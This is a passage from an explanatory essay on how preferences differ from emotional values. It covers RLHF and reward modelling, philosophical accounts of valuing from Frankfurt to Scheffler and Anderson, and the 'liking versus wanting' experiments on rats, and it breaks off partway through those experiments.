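# Preferences and Emotional Values: The Distinction and What It Means for Specifying AI Objectives

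## What preferences, values and emotions are, and how an AI system gets its objective

Preferences and emotional values are two ways in which things matter to people. A preference ranks one option above another. Something has emotional value for a person when its worth to them shows in the joy, grief, pride, fear or guilt they feel about what happens to it. The two usually agree, but a person can choose something and later grieve over the choice. The difference matters for AI because developers teach chatbots much of what counts as a good answer by collecting people's choices between answers, and those choices may or may not reflect what people hold dear.

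Suppose a man has fallen out with his brother and asks a chatbot whether he should write to him. The screen shows two answers side by side and a request to pick the better one. Answer A is that he was right and doesn't need to write. Answer B is that he might write, and begin with an apology for his own part in the quarrel. He picks A and later regrets it.

### Preference, desire, valuing, emotion and affect

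When the man clicks "this answer is better", the company that runs the chatbot records a preference. In philosophy, a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts in the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Economists call a preference revealed when a person's choice shows it and stated when the person puts it into words, and the click has elements of both. A waiter who asks whether you would prefer soup or salad only wants to know which to bring, while an economist often means a ranking that takes in everything the person thinks relevant. The man's click is certainly a preference in the waiter's sense, but much less clearly one in the economist's, since he may have picked the answer he would rather read over the one he would rather act on.

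A desire has one object, whereas a preference needs two. For example, a man can desire to have been in the right and, at the same time, desire his brother's company.

To value something is to care about it in a way one stands behind. If he values his brother, then when calm he would say that the bond matters, and he would not wish to care about it less. He may not stand behind his wish for vindication in this way, and might think poorly of himself for feeling it. Approval, which is close to valuing, is a considered judgement that he endorses an act or outcome. He could easily withhold approval from his own click an hour later.

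The regret is an emotion: a response that is about something and evaluates it, here as a loss. Two people can lose the same job and respond with anger and with joy, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, because each evaluates the event differently. Moods typically lack this feature. A man can be low all week about nothing in particular, but he cannot regret nothing in particular. Affect is simpler still, the felt pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience and its intensity. Reading answer A was pleasant and reading answer B stung a little. So his affect on the day favoured A, and his later emotion favours B. (Psychologists also separate wanting a thing from liking it once one has it, a split that some of the experiments on choice and feeling turn on.)

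Theorists disagree about what an emotion is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists feeling, motivational and evaluative theories as the main contenders, along with hybrids. Emotions also vary a good deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that surprise has a typical facial expression and regret has none. Rage moves people to act, while sadness often does not. Some philosophers conclude that the everyday category of emotion is not a single natural kind. This variation also means that no single outward sign is an adequate measure of emotion. A camera trained on the man's face could catch his surprise at answer B and miss his regret.

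"Emotional value" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means the worth a thing has for a person that shows in the person's tendency to feel joy, grief, pride, fear or guilt over how the thing fares. The person need not feel anything at the moment. The man can go for months without thinking of his brother, and the brother still has emotional value for him if bad news about the brother would upset him badly. The flattering reply gave him a pleasant minute but has little or no emotional value for him, since he would not mourn its deletion. The definition doesn't require these feelings to be wise. People grieve over things that deserve less grief, and the man's regret does not prove that B was the better answer, since his brother might have thrown the letter away.

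### How comparisons become an objective

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A rule called the reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and training adjusts the system to increase the total. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for good advice about a brother. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the technique of that name (RLHF) to problems like this, where the objective is hard to specify. People can often tell which of two answers is better well before they can write down what makes it better.

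The modern form of the idea comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. People typically took three to five seconds to decide. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no one had an obvious formula. In some domains, people found it easier to compare clips than to score them, and the comparisons taught the system just as much. People could also say they were unable to compare two clips, and the researchers then left that pair out of the data. This is harmless for backflips, but when someone has to choose between their pride and their brother, "I can't compare these" might be the most informative answer they could give.

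Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. Next the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs of answers to compare. The researchers then trained a reward model on these pairs, a second neural network that predicts the quality of an answer to a prompt as a single number.

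The link between pairs and numbers is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often the stronger player wins.

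Fitting runs the formula backwards. Suppose a large number of raters see the two answers about the brother and 73% pick A. Write g for the gap rA − rB and σ(g) for the probability that the formula gives. The standard measure of misfit is −0.73 ln σ(g) − 0.27 ln(1 − σ(g)), and its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − 0.73. The misfit is therefore smallest where σ(g) equals 0.73, which means

g = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99.

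So a 73% majority gives a gap of about 1, a 60% majority 0.41, a 90% majority 2.2, and an even split zero.

This calculation leaves out the raters' reasons and feelings. Some of the 73% may think the man really was wronged. Others may have liked the confident tone or been in a hurry, and some of the 27% may have lost a brother themselves. The gap is 0.99 whatever their reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, in a culture and often under time pressure. A labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert says the single number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with the rater's psychology and the influence of the screen layout. None of this makes the formula a mistake. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the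 score in the Bradley-Terry model stands for whatever the raters used to decide, and the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

The fitted scores also mostly leave out strength of feeling. The gap between A and B is large when every rater slightly prefers A, because nearly all of them pick it, but zero when half the raters care passionately about A and half about B. Intensity can still affect the scores somewhat, because the model assumes that a wider gap makes choices more reliable, and people who care a great deal about a question may well answer it more consistently. But the score then reflects consistency, which a strong habit also produces. Developers sometimes ask raters how much better one answer is. Lambert reports that early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale for this, but the researchers still reduced each rating to "A" or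 "B" before training.

The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both rA and rB leaves every prediction unchanged, so we cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether A and B are both good answers or both bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention at the average score of their contractors' own examples. If no rater ever saw a third answer, such as a question to the man about what he was hoping for from his brother, the reward model would still give it a score, but that score would be an extrapolation.

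In the last step the developer trains the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the version that had learned by imitation:

reward − β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability before).

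The constant β, which the raters don't choose, sets how heavily the rule penalizes the drift. If the man's two answers are the only ones available and start out equally likely, the chatbot does best under this rule by giving them odds of exp(g/β) to 1 in favor of answer A. With β at 1, that matches the raters' own split of 73 to 27. With β at 0.2, the chatbot gives answer A about 99% of the time, so users almost never see the answer the minority preferred.

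The method worked very well by the measure its developers chose. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, which the researchers considered high for such a complex task. But these labelers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the users wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses could differ from the users' intentions. A labeler rating advice about a stranger's brother also has no personal stake in that advice. The researchers state that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

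RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes three kinds of training that follow the initial training on large amounts of text. Instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes style and subtler qualities that are hard to quantify. A newer kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Other AI systems now also supply some of the preference labels, though the proportions for the latest models are not public. Advice on a letter to a brother has no answer key for a program to check against, so it still depends heavily on a person's or an AI system's judgement of which reply is better.

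In reinforcement learning, a "value" is a forecast of the total future reward a system can expect from its present situation, and the value function is the rule that produces the forecast. Lambert observes that both this sense and the moral one appear in RLHF papers, and that writers do not always distinguish them. For example, a half-written reply telling the man he was right all along has a high value in the technical sense if the finished reply will score well, regardless of whether he values his brother.

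Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour instead of comparisons. The researcher records what a person does and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been optimal. A machine can then train on that function. The approach suits tasks that people can demonstrate, and Christiano and colleagues turned to comparisons partly because nobody can demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to reward modelling, though the RLHF literature seldom mentions it. In the case of the brothers, the researcher would start from the years without a letter. That record fits a man who does not care about his brother, but it fits equally well a man who cares very much and fears a rebuff even more, or one who believes he has the wrong address. To choose among these explanations, the researcher has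 to make assumptions about what the man knew and how rationally he acted, which cannot be determined from his behaviour alone.

### What an AI system could aim at

All of this concerns how to give a system an objective. Which objective to give it is a separate question, and the philosopher Iason Gabriel has set out six candidates for what an AI system might align with. With the man and his brother filled in, they are:

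- **Instructions.** The system does what he literally tells it to do, so a question about whether to write gets a yes or a no.
- **Expressed intentions.** It does what he meant by the request, which was probably to get help in thinking the matter through.
- **Revealed preferences.** It does what his behaviour shows he prefers. He picked A, so he gets more answers like A.
- **Informed preferences.** It does what he would want if he were rational and well informed, including about how he will feel next year.
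- **Interest or well-being.** It does what is best for him, objectively speaking, and most accounts of a good life include close relationships.
- **Values.** It does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that, and here the brother's claims may count as well as the man's.

Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these, and he thinks the hard part is finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practised it is closest to revealed preferences, with the raters' choices standing in for the user's. Emotional value is not on the list by name, but it could be included through informed preferences, if a well-informed person would take their future regret into account, or through well-being or values. People disagree about which of these three is right.

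The preferentist approach holds that preferences represent human values adequately and are the right target for AI. Someone who takes this view can reply to the story of the brothers that the man chose without knowing how he would feel. Had he known, he would have preferred B, so his regret shows only that his preference was badly informed. If this reply is right, developers need better comparisons, perhaps collected months after the advice. If it is wrong, what he cares about was never a ranking of answers, and developers may not find it by collecting more comparisons of the same sort.

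We therefore need evidence on two questions. The first is whether emotional values differ from preferences at all, including the preferences people would have if they were better informed. The second is whether a reward learned from human judgements can capture emotional values. Even if emotional values do differ from preferences, a reward model might still capture them, because people's choices might track what they care about closely enough.

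## Philosophical arguments that valuing is more than preferring

An addict who takes a drug does what he wants, yet many people would hesitate to say he does it freely. In trying to account for this hesitation, philosophers working on free will in the 1970s had to explain how a desire can move someone to pursue something he doesn't value. Their answers bear on whether what people care about is more than a ranking of options, even the ranking they would give if they were better informed.

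### Wanting what one does not value

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire, or to be rid of one. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug because he thinks it would help him understand his patients. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and might even make sure he can't. Usually, though, people want to act on the desires they want to have. A man who wants to have the desire to concentrate on his work, for example, wants to act on that desire rather than on competing ones. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition.

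He then describes three addicts with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict hates his condition. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win, but it never does. The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins, even though he can reason well about how to get the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade.

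If we see only that each man takes the drug whenever he can, the three have the same revealed preference. A longer record might distinguish them, because the unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to quit and the willing addict doesn't try. So the example is an argument against inferring a person's preferences from one kind of choice, but not against learning from behaviour in general.

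Frankfurt's account also does not show that valuing differs from preferring. He says in a footnote that second-order volitions express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences", and that people may form them capriciously. On his account, the unwilling addict has a preference about his own desires that the wanton lacks. A preferentist could accept this and give the higher-order preference more weight.

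Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) objects that nothing in Frankfurt's account explains why a second-order desire should get more weight, since it is just one more desire. If a man can be indifferent to which of his cravings wins, he can be just as indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins, and adding a third order would only repeat the problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this, and held that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to go to a higher order, and that if the commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are irrelevant. He also thought that Frankfurt had the sequence wrong. In his view, people deciding what to do usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not by inspecting their desires, and the wish to be moved by the matching desire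 comes afterwards.

Watson's alternative goes back to Plato, who held that thinking something good is different from wanting it and is a source of motivation in its own right. Watson's examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. In decision theory, a person gives each possible outcome an initial value, weights it by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected total. According to Watson, the mother gives drowning her child no positive initial value, not even a small one that her love for the child outweighs, but she still wants to do it.

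Watson's next two cases make the difference between an outweighed value and an absent one clearer. One man decides that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, though he thinks there is something to be said for sex. Another thinks his sexual urges are the work of the devil. Suppose, for illustration, that the celibate gives sex a value of 3 and abstinence 8, while the other man gives abstinence 8 and makes no entry for sex. Both men rank abstinence first and abstain, but in Watson's description only the celibate has given up something worth having.

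A decision theorist could reply that choices between gambles would reveal the difference, because the celibate would accept a smaller chance of abstinence in exchange for some chance of sex. This is partly right, since gambles can measure how far apart two options are. But like reward scores, utilities measured this way have no natural zero, so we could not tell a small positive value from none unless we also knew which outcome the man regards as neutral.

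Watson admits that people may rarely desire things they don't value at all. More often, a person values a thing somewhat but wants it far more than they value it. He identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would, in a cool moment and without self-deception, describe as making up a good and defensible life. The cool moment matters because a desire can temporarily change what people say is good, so when we ask people what they value can matter as much as how we ask.

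He also says that the distinction will be hard to draw in terms of behaviour, because valuing something and merely wanting it both involve being disposed to try to get it. But if a man claimed to value his brother's company and was never inclined to seek it, we would have good reason to doubt him. Behaviour can therefore count against a claim about someone's values, though behaviour alone seldom identifies what those values are.

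### Where the emotions fit

Watson places anger and fear mostly on the side of desire, since both can arise and persist whatever the person thinks is good. He treats some guilt the same way. A woman raised to believe that divorce is wicked may see no justification for staying in her marriage and still feel guilty at the thought of leaving. Watson would say that she has a trained aversion to divorce and doesn't value staying married. He therefore doesn't claim that people's values are found in their feelings, though he thinks some of the things people value most depend on appetite. We would lose something if nourishment came in tasteless capsules and nobody was ever hungry, even though hunger itself has nothing to do with judging what is good.

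This creates a problem for the idea of emotional value. If being prone to joy, grief and guilt over something were enough for valuing it, the woman would value her marriage. But if valuing were only judging something good, emotions would play no part in it. Watson himself later rejected the second view. According to Kubala's *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (2017), he wrote in 1987 that his earlier work had conflated valuing with judging good. One of Kubala's examples, taken from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, is that a person can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them. Someone can in principle judge any number of things valuable, but nobody has the time or emotional capacity to value them all.

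Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing" (2010) combines judgement and emotion. As Kubala sets it out, valuing something for its own sake has four conditions:

1. The person believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. The person is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the context.
3. The person is disposed to experience these emotions as merited or appropriate.
4. The person is disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action, where they are relevant.

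The mother with the screaming child lacks the belief that the first condition requires. She has a strong urge to drown the child, but she doesn't think there is anything good about doing so.

The second condition requires a range of emotions. In Kubala's example, someone who values opera might be ecstatic at the finale of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. Similarly, a man who values his brother is afraid when his brother is ill, relieved when he recovers and hurt when he doesn't call. His emotions depend on how his brother is doing and what happens between them, so we could not replace the condition with a quantity of pleasure.

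Scheffler's third condition deals with the woman who feels guilty about divorce but doesn't see her guilt as called for. An opera-goer who is embarrassed at being moved to tears is in a similar position. Fitting attitude theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes them, analyze value itself in terms of the attitudes that are fitting or appropriate. On such a theory, roughly, a thing is admirable if admiration for it is fitting. Scheffler's condition concerns only how the person experiences the emotion, and the person may be wrong about what deserves it.

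The fourth condition concerns action. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler applies it to relationships. Valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means treating the other person's needs, interests and desires as reasons that one would not have had without the relationship. A minor operation gives the man a reason to telephone if the patient is his brother, but not if the patient is a stranger in another city.

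A person can have a preference without meeting the second or third condition. Someone may prefer a brass door handle to a steel one, and always choose it, without being prone to any particular emotion about door handles. People can also share a preference but differ in what they value. Suppose two neighbours both prefer that the village church stay open, one because it keeps up the price of his house and the other because her parents married there. If the church burns down and an insurer compensates him for the fall in his house's price, he has nothing left to regret, but she would still have something to regret however much she was paid.

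Kubala, one of Scheffler's critics, agrees that valuing involves emotions and motives but denies that it requires the first condition, the belief that the thing is valuable. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time. Living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, Rafael starts going to pubs to watch the matches and learn about the German players. He is crestfallen when Germany loses the final, and he isn't ashamed of his disappointment. When someone asks him whether following football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable.

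One could object that Rafael really values the atmosphere of the tournament rather than football itself. Kubala suggests waiting to see whether he still watches matches and cares about the results once the tournament is over. One could also object that Rafael must implicitly believe that football is valuable, whatever he says. Kubala answers that our only grounds for crediting him with that belief would be his emotions and behaviour. This answer is persuasive even if one sides with Scheffler, because either way Rafael's feelings and behaviour would show us what he cares about, and his stated opinion would mislead us.

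*Valuing ice cream sandwiches* sorts the literature into accounts on which valuing is a kind of desire, accounts on which it is a judgement, and mixed accounts that add emotions. It finds the mixed accounts, which include Scheffler's, more plausible. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) treats valuing as a single conative attitude, closer to wanting and striving than to believing, that underlies a person's stable dispositions to feel and act in certain ways. She takes emotions to be signs of valuing, whereas Scheffler takes them to be part of it. A defender of preference will find her account easier to accept, since a conative attitude is at least related to desire. But this attitude, like a desire, has one object, so it is not a comparison between options as a preference is.

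### Different ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson attacks ranking more directly in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She holds that people value things in different ways, including love, respect, admiration and use. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* summarizes her view as saying that to value a person or thing for its own sake is to respond to it with positive emotions, though not just any favorable emotion will do. Each way of valuing has its own standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. Parents who love their children are proud when the children achieve something and alarmed when they are in danger, and both reactions are part of that love.

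Suppose a woman loves her dog, respects the judge who ruled against her, admires a pianist and uses a hammer. If we asked her to rank the four, she might put the dog first and the hammer last. We still wouldn't know that she could replace the hammer with another of the same make but couldn't replace the dog that way, that respecting the judge means obeying the ruling even while disagreeing with it, or that admiring the pianist doesn't require looking after him. If we assumed that she values all four in the same way but in different amounts, we would treat the dog as more valuable than the hammer but just as replaceable.

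One could reply that a ranking would reproduce everything she does if we asked her for enough of the right comparisons, such as "my dog" against "an identical dog and $1,000", or "obeying the ruling" against "ignoring it". This reply shows that Anderson's argument cannot be that no ranking could match the behaviour of someone who loves, respects and admires. The argument must instead be that the way she values each thing explains her ranking, so we need to understand love to know which comparisons to ask about and how she would answer the ones we never asked.

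### Whether emotions detect value

Some philosophers go beyond treating emotions as part of valuing or as signs of it. They claim that we perceive what is valuable through our emotions, somewhat as we perceive what is in front of us through sight. Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring are two of the best-known defenders of this view. Poellner's *Phenomenology and the Perceptual Model of Emotion* describes it as the view that emotional experiences, in favorable circumstances, disclose value properties to the people who have them. Fear would then present something as dangerous, and grief would present it as a loss. If this is right, a man's regret over an unwritten letter is evidence that he had something to lose, and he may learn this from the regret itself.

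The standard test for such theories is the recalcitrant emotion, one that persists against the person's better judgement. For example, someone may fear a spider on the wall while knowing it is harmless. If fear were simply a judgement that something is dangerous, this person would be judging that the spider is dangerous and that it isn't, which seems too harsh a description of such a common state. The perceptual theory handles this case better because people can see one thing and believe another without contradicting themselves. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. On the perceptual theory, the spider likewise appears dangerous to the frightened person, who knows that it isn't.

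But the comparison also works against the theory. We don't criticize anyone for seeing the lines as unequal, but we tend to think there is something unreasonable about fearing a harmless spider, and people go to therapy to get over such fears. Tappolet answers that training can change emotional dispositions in a way that it mostly can't change eyesight, so it makes sense to expect people to work on them. This seems a fair explanation of why we send people to therapy, but it is less clear that it explains why the fear seems unreasonable before any therapy has had time to work.

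A related worry is that fear seems to be a response to a danger the person is already aware of. We ask people for their reasons for being afraid, and they answer by pointing to the danger, but we don't ask people for their reasons for seeing a table. Mueller (2017) defends a view of this sort, arguing that emotions are ways of acknowledging values we are already aware of, rather than what makes us aware of them. On his view, in regretting, the man would be acknowledging a loss he had already grasped in some other way.

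The dispute matters less than it might seem for finding out what people care about, because an observer can use the regret as evidence on either view. Emotions are fallible on both views, as the spider example shows. The person is afraid but doesn't see the fear as merited, so they fail Scheffler's third condition. The fear still gives them some reason to act. Watson notes that when leaving any desire unsatisfied causes suffering, the person has a reason to get rid of the desire, whether by satisfying it or in some other way. Similarly, we can't tell from the fear alone whether a person who fears spiders wants someone to take the spider away or wants to stop being afraid.

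### The defence of preference

Defenders of preference can answer most of these arguments by saying that their critics use the word too narrowly. The most careful version of this reply draws on the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman, who argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that preferences in economics are total comparative evaluations. In this inclusive sense, duty, loyalty, pleasure and expected future feelings all count towards the ranking. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether someone followed their preferences or their conscience, because the preference already includes whatever weight they give to conscience.

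Preferences in this sense also differ from choices, because choices depend on beliefs as well. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her.

This accounts for many of the cases. The squash player has an urge to hit his opponent but, all things considered, prefers not to. The neighbour whose parents married in the church prefers the church to any sum the insurer might offer. Her attachment helps determine her preferences, so it doesn't compete with them.

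The unwilling addict is a harder case. If his preference is his overall judgement of what is better, he prefers to abstain, but he acts against that preference every day, so his preferences no longer explain what he does. If his preference is instead whatever explains his conduct, given his beliefs, then he prefers the drug, and we can no longer assume that people endorse what they prefer. Economists would like a single concept of preference that both explains what people do and reflects what they endorse. One concept can do both for most shopping, but it is hard to see how it could for addiction, and perhaps for some late-night phone use.

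Hausman's view also supports the preferentist approach to AI only in part, because he denies that satisfying people's preferences is the same as making them better off. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and as good evidence only under certain conditions, such as when people are well informed and choosing with their own interests in mind.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a leading advocate of building AI around human preferences, uses the word "preferences" even more broadly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. By preferences he means everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Suppose a man watched two films, each showing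 in full detail a life he might lead, and said which life he would rather have. The films would include his brother's wedding, the years of silence and the funeral, so whatever emotional value the brother has would affect which film he picks.

Russell's definition is broad enough to be a good answer to the charge that preferences leave out feelings. But nobody has actually watched films of the lives they might lead, so a click on one of two chatbot answers is at most weak evidence of how the person would rank whole lives. Russell's proposal allows for this, since the machine is supposed to stay uncertain about what people prefer. A company that trains on clicks as though they were the objective can't use his definition to defend itself against the charge.

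The definition also makes the preferentist approach less informative. If "preference" means everything a person cares about, then preferences represent what people care about by definition, and we learn nothing about how to find out what that is. To make a claim that could be false, we have to say which comparisons count, who makes them, and in what state of mind.

People who take this route usually settle on the preferences the person would have with full information and a clear head. They then have to explain why those conditions are the right ones. We don't consult the mother at the moment of her urge, and we wouldn't consult her under hypnosis either, however well informed she was. If we choose the conditions because they bring out what she really values, then her values come first and the idealized preferences are a way of finding them. A preferentist can reply that certain conditions,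 such as knowing the facts and reasoning without mistakes, are good for forming any attitude, and that we can see this without a prior idea of her values. This is probably the best reply, but whether it is good enough depends on whether knowledge and sound reasoning alone would rule out a desire like the mother's, and philosophers have disagreed about that at least since Hume.

### From philosophy to the objectives of AI

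In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply these arguments to how developers give AI systems their objectives. They divide the preferentist approach into four claims. The first is that people more or less act to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, maximize expected utility. The third is that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and the fourth is that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. One can accept some of these claims and reject others, though the researchers note that most approaches assume at least two.

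Their main argument about values is that people construct their preferences. They call a preference a "thin" concept because it only orders two options. The ordering looks the same whether it records a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favor. People's reasons are usually "thick", in that calling a remark honest or funny, or a meal healthy, both describes and evaluates it. The researchers argue that people build their preferences out of such concepts, often on the spot, and that a system which learns only the resulting order will have trouble predicting what people would endorse in a situation nobody has compared before.

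Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that storing a list of comparisons between whole futures instead would take up far too much space and give little or no guidance in a new situation. If a life turned on only 30 yes-or-no decisions, there would be about a billion possible lives and more than 500 quadrillion pairs to compare. Developers therefore use reward functions, which are compact. The researchers agree that compactness is worth keeping, but they ask what a compact rule should be about.

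One answer is to treat each value as a feature. A developer could score a response for honesty, kindness and usefulness and use a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. The researchers see much merit in this but think it falls short for two reasons. First, one can't simply read these features off a response. To judge whether advice is helpful, for example, one has to work out what the person was trying to achieve and whether the advice got them closer to it. Second, a weighted sum assumes that people can always trade one value against another.

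People sometimes can't rank two options. In one of the paper's examples, a person must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she runs a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose she can't say which is better. If the two options were equal for her, an extra $100 a year in either country would make that option better. If she still can't say which is better with the extra $100, the options were not equal, and neither was better. The researchers call this a preferential gap. Giving each option a single score can't represent it, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. They also cite experimental evidence that people have such gaps.

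They propose replacing a single ranking with a three-stage model called Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide. The man deciding whether to write to his brother would first evaluate the two options separately under each of his values. Writing does well on loyalty and badly on pride, and how it does on honesty depends on what he writes. Next he would try to commensurate the values, or work out how they trade off in this situation. He might decide that pride shouldn't count for much between brothers, or he might find that he can't weigh his loyalty to his brother against his loyalty to his wife, whom the brother insulted. Finally, he acts on whatever ordering he has, even if it is incomplete. The model is meant to describe people, but the researchers don't suggest that anyone goes through all three stages for every decision, since habit often takes over.

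On this account, we can still learn much from choices. A system could treat a choice as evidence about the values behind it, and give more weight to choices people made after longer deliberation. The researchers doubt that choices would be enough, and suggest combining them with what language models learn from text about how people use words such as "loyal" and "honest". They reject making the preference itself the goal. They consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks and for situations where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

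This model has no separate stage for emotions. Its evaluations come from concepts, and a person could in principle apply the concept of loyalty correctly and feel nothing. So the model supports the claim that values are more than preferences, but it doesn't establish this for emotional values. That would also require something like Scheffler's second and third conditions. One could add them to the first stage, where the man's dread of a rebuff and shame at his silence would affect how he judges the options, and he would ask which of these feelings the situation warrants.

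The researchers' positive proposal doesn't mention emotional value either. They would align an AI system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. This doesn't follow from the claim that preferences are constructed, since someone could accept that claim and conclude that a system should aim directly at the user's values or well-being, both of which are on Gabriel's list of possible targets. The proposal also depends on the argument that preferences change and conflict from one context to another, and that people's values differ too much for one system to serve them all. The researchers say that they cover a lot of ground briefly and are not trying to give a decisive argument for any one thesis.

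Silver and colleagues, whom the paper cites on the opposing side, argued in 2021 that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximizing reward. A preferentist can reply that, if they are right, the three-stage model must correspond to some reward function, however complicated. A preferentist can also grant that people construct their preferences but argue that this doesn't matter, just as one can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. This second response is good if the system acts in situations similar to those in which people made their comparisons. It is much weaker for a system that gives advice on almost anything to people whose circumstances its trainers never saw.

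### What the arguments leave open

The cases establish that what a person wants can differ from what they value, but not how often this happens. Watson thought the most radical cases were rare. If the milder ones are rare too, a reward model that learns from choices will be right about people's values nearly all the time, which Frankfurt and Anderson need not dispute. A developer could then agree with every argument against the preferentist approach and still reasonably keep collecting click data.

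Philosophers also can't determine by reflection alone whether better information would close the gap, as a preferentist would say it would for the man who picked the flattering answer. If people who can foresee their feelings reliably choose in line with them, the preferentist is right to blame the gap on ignorance. If people foresee their feelings accurately, choose against them anyway, and later see their regret as merited, ignorance can't be the explanation. Researchers can test this by asking people what they would choose and what they expect to feel, and comparing the answers.

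## Experiments in which choice and feeling come apart

Comparing choice with feeling requires a measure of feeling that doesn't depend on choice. If our only evidence that a rat likes a food were that it eats it, we could never discover a rat that eats what it doesn't like. Researchers can ask people to rate an experience while they are having it, and with rats they film facial reactions.

### Liking without wanting

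Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren introduced the taste reactivity test in 1978. Grill (2014) recalls in *Ingestive Classics* that they wanted a way to explain why some treatments make rodents eat less, since experimenters can learn little from a rat that never approaches its food. In the test, an experimenter infuses a solution into the rat's mouth through a thin tube, so the rat tastes it without approaching or choosing anything. Rats respond to sugar by licking their paws and sticking out their tongues, and to bitter quinine by gaping and rubbing their chins. Human infants, apes and monkeys make corresponding faces.

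Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, used the test to study dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the 1980s they, like most of their colleagues, thought dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards, so they expected rats without it to show less pleasure at sweet tastes. *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (Berridge, Venier and Robinson, 1989) reported that these rats stopped eating altogether, but that their reactions to tastes were essentially unchanged.

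Berridge and Robinson (1998) later reported a more severe version. They injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine cells and ten control rats with a harmless solution, then fed the injured rats by tube. To test whether liking survives once wanting has gone, they analysed only the 12 injured rats that ate nothing by themselves throughout the 17 days. On average, these rats had lost 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, two parts of the brain's reward circuitry. Three had lost about 99% or more in both. The 12 rats made about as many pleasure reactions to sugar solution as the controls did, and both groups made more when the solution was stronger.

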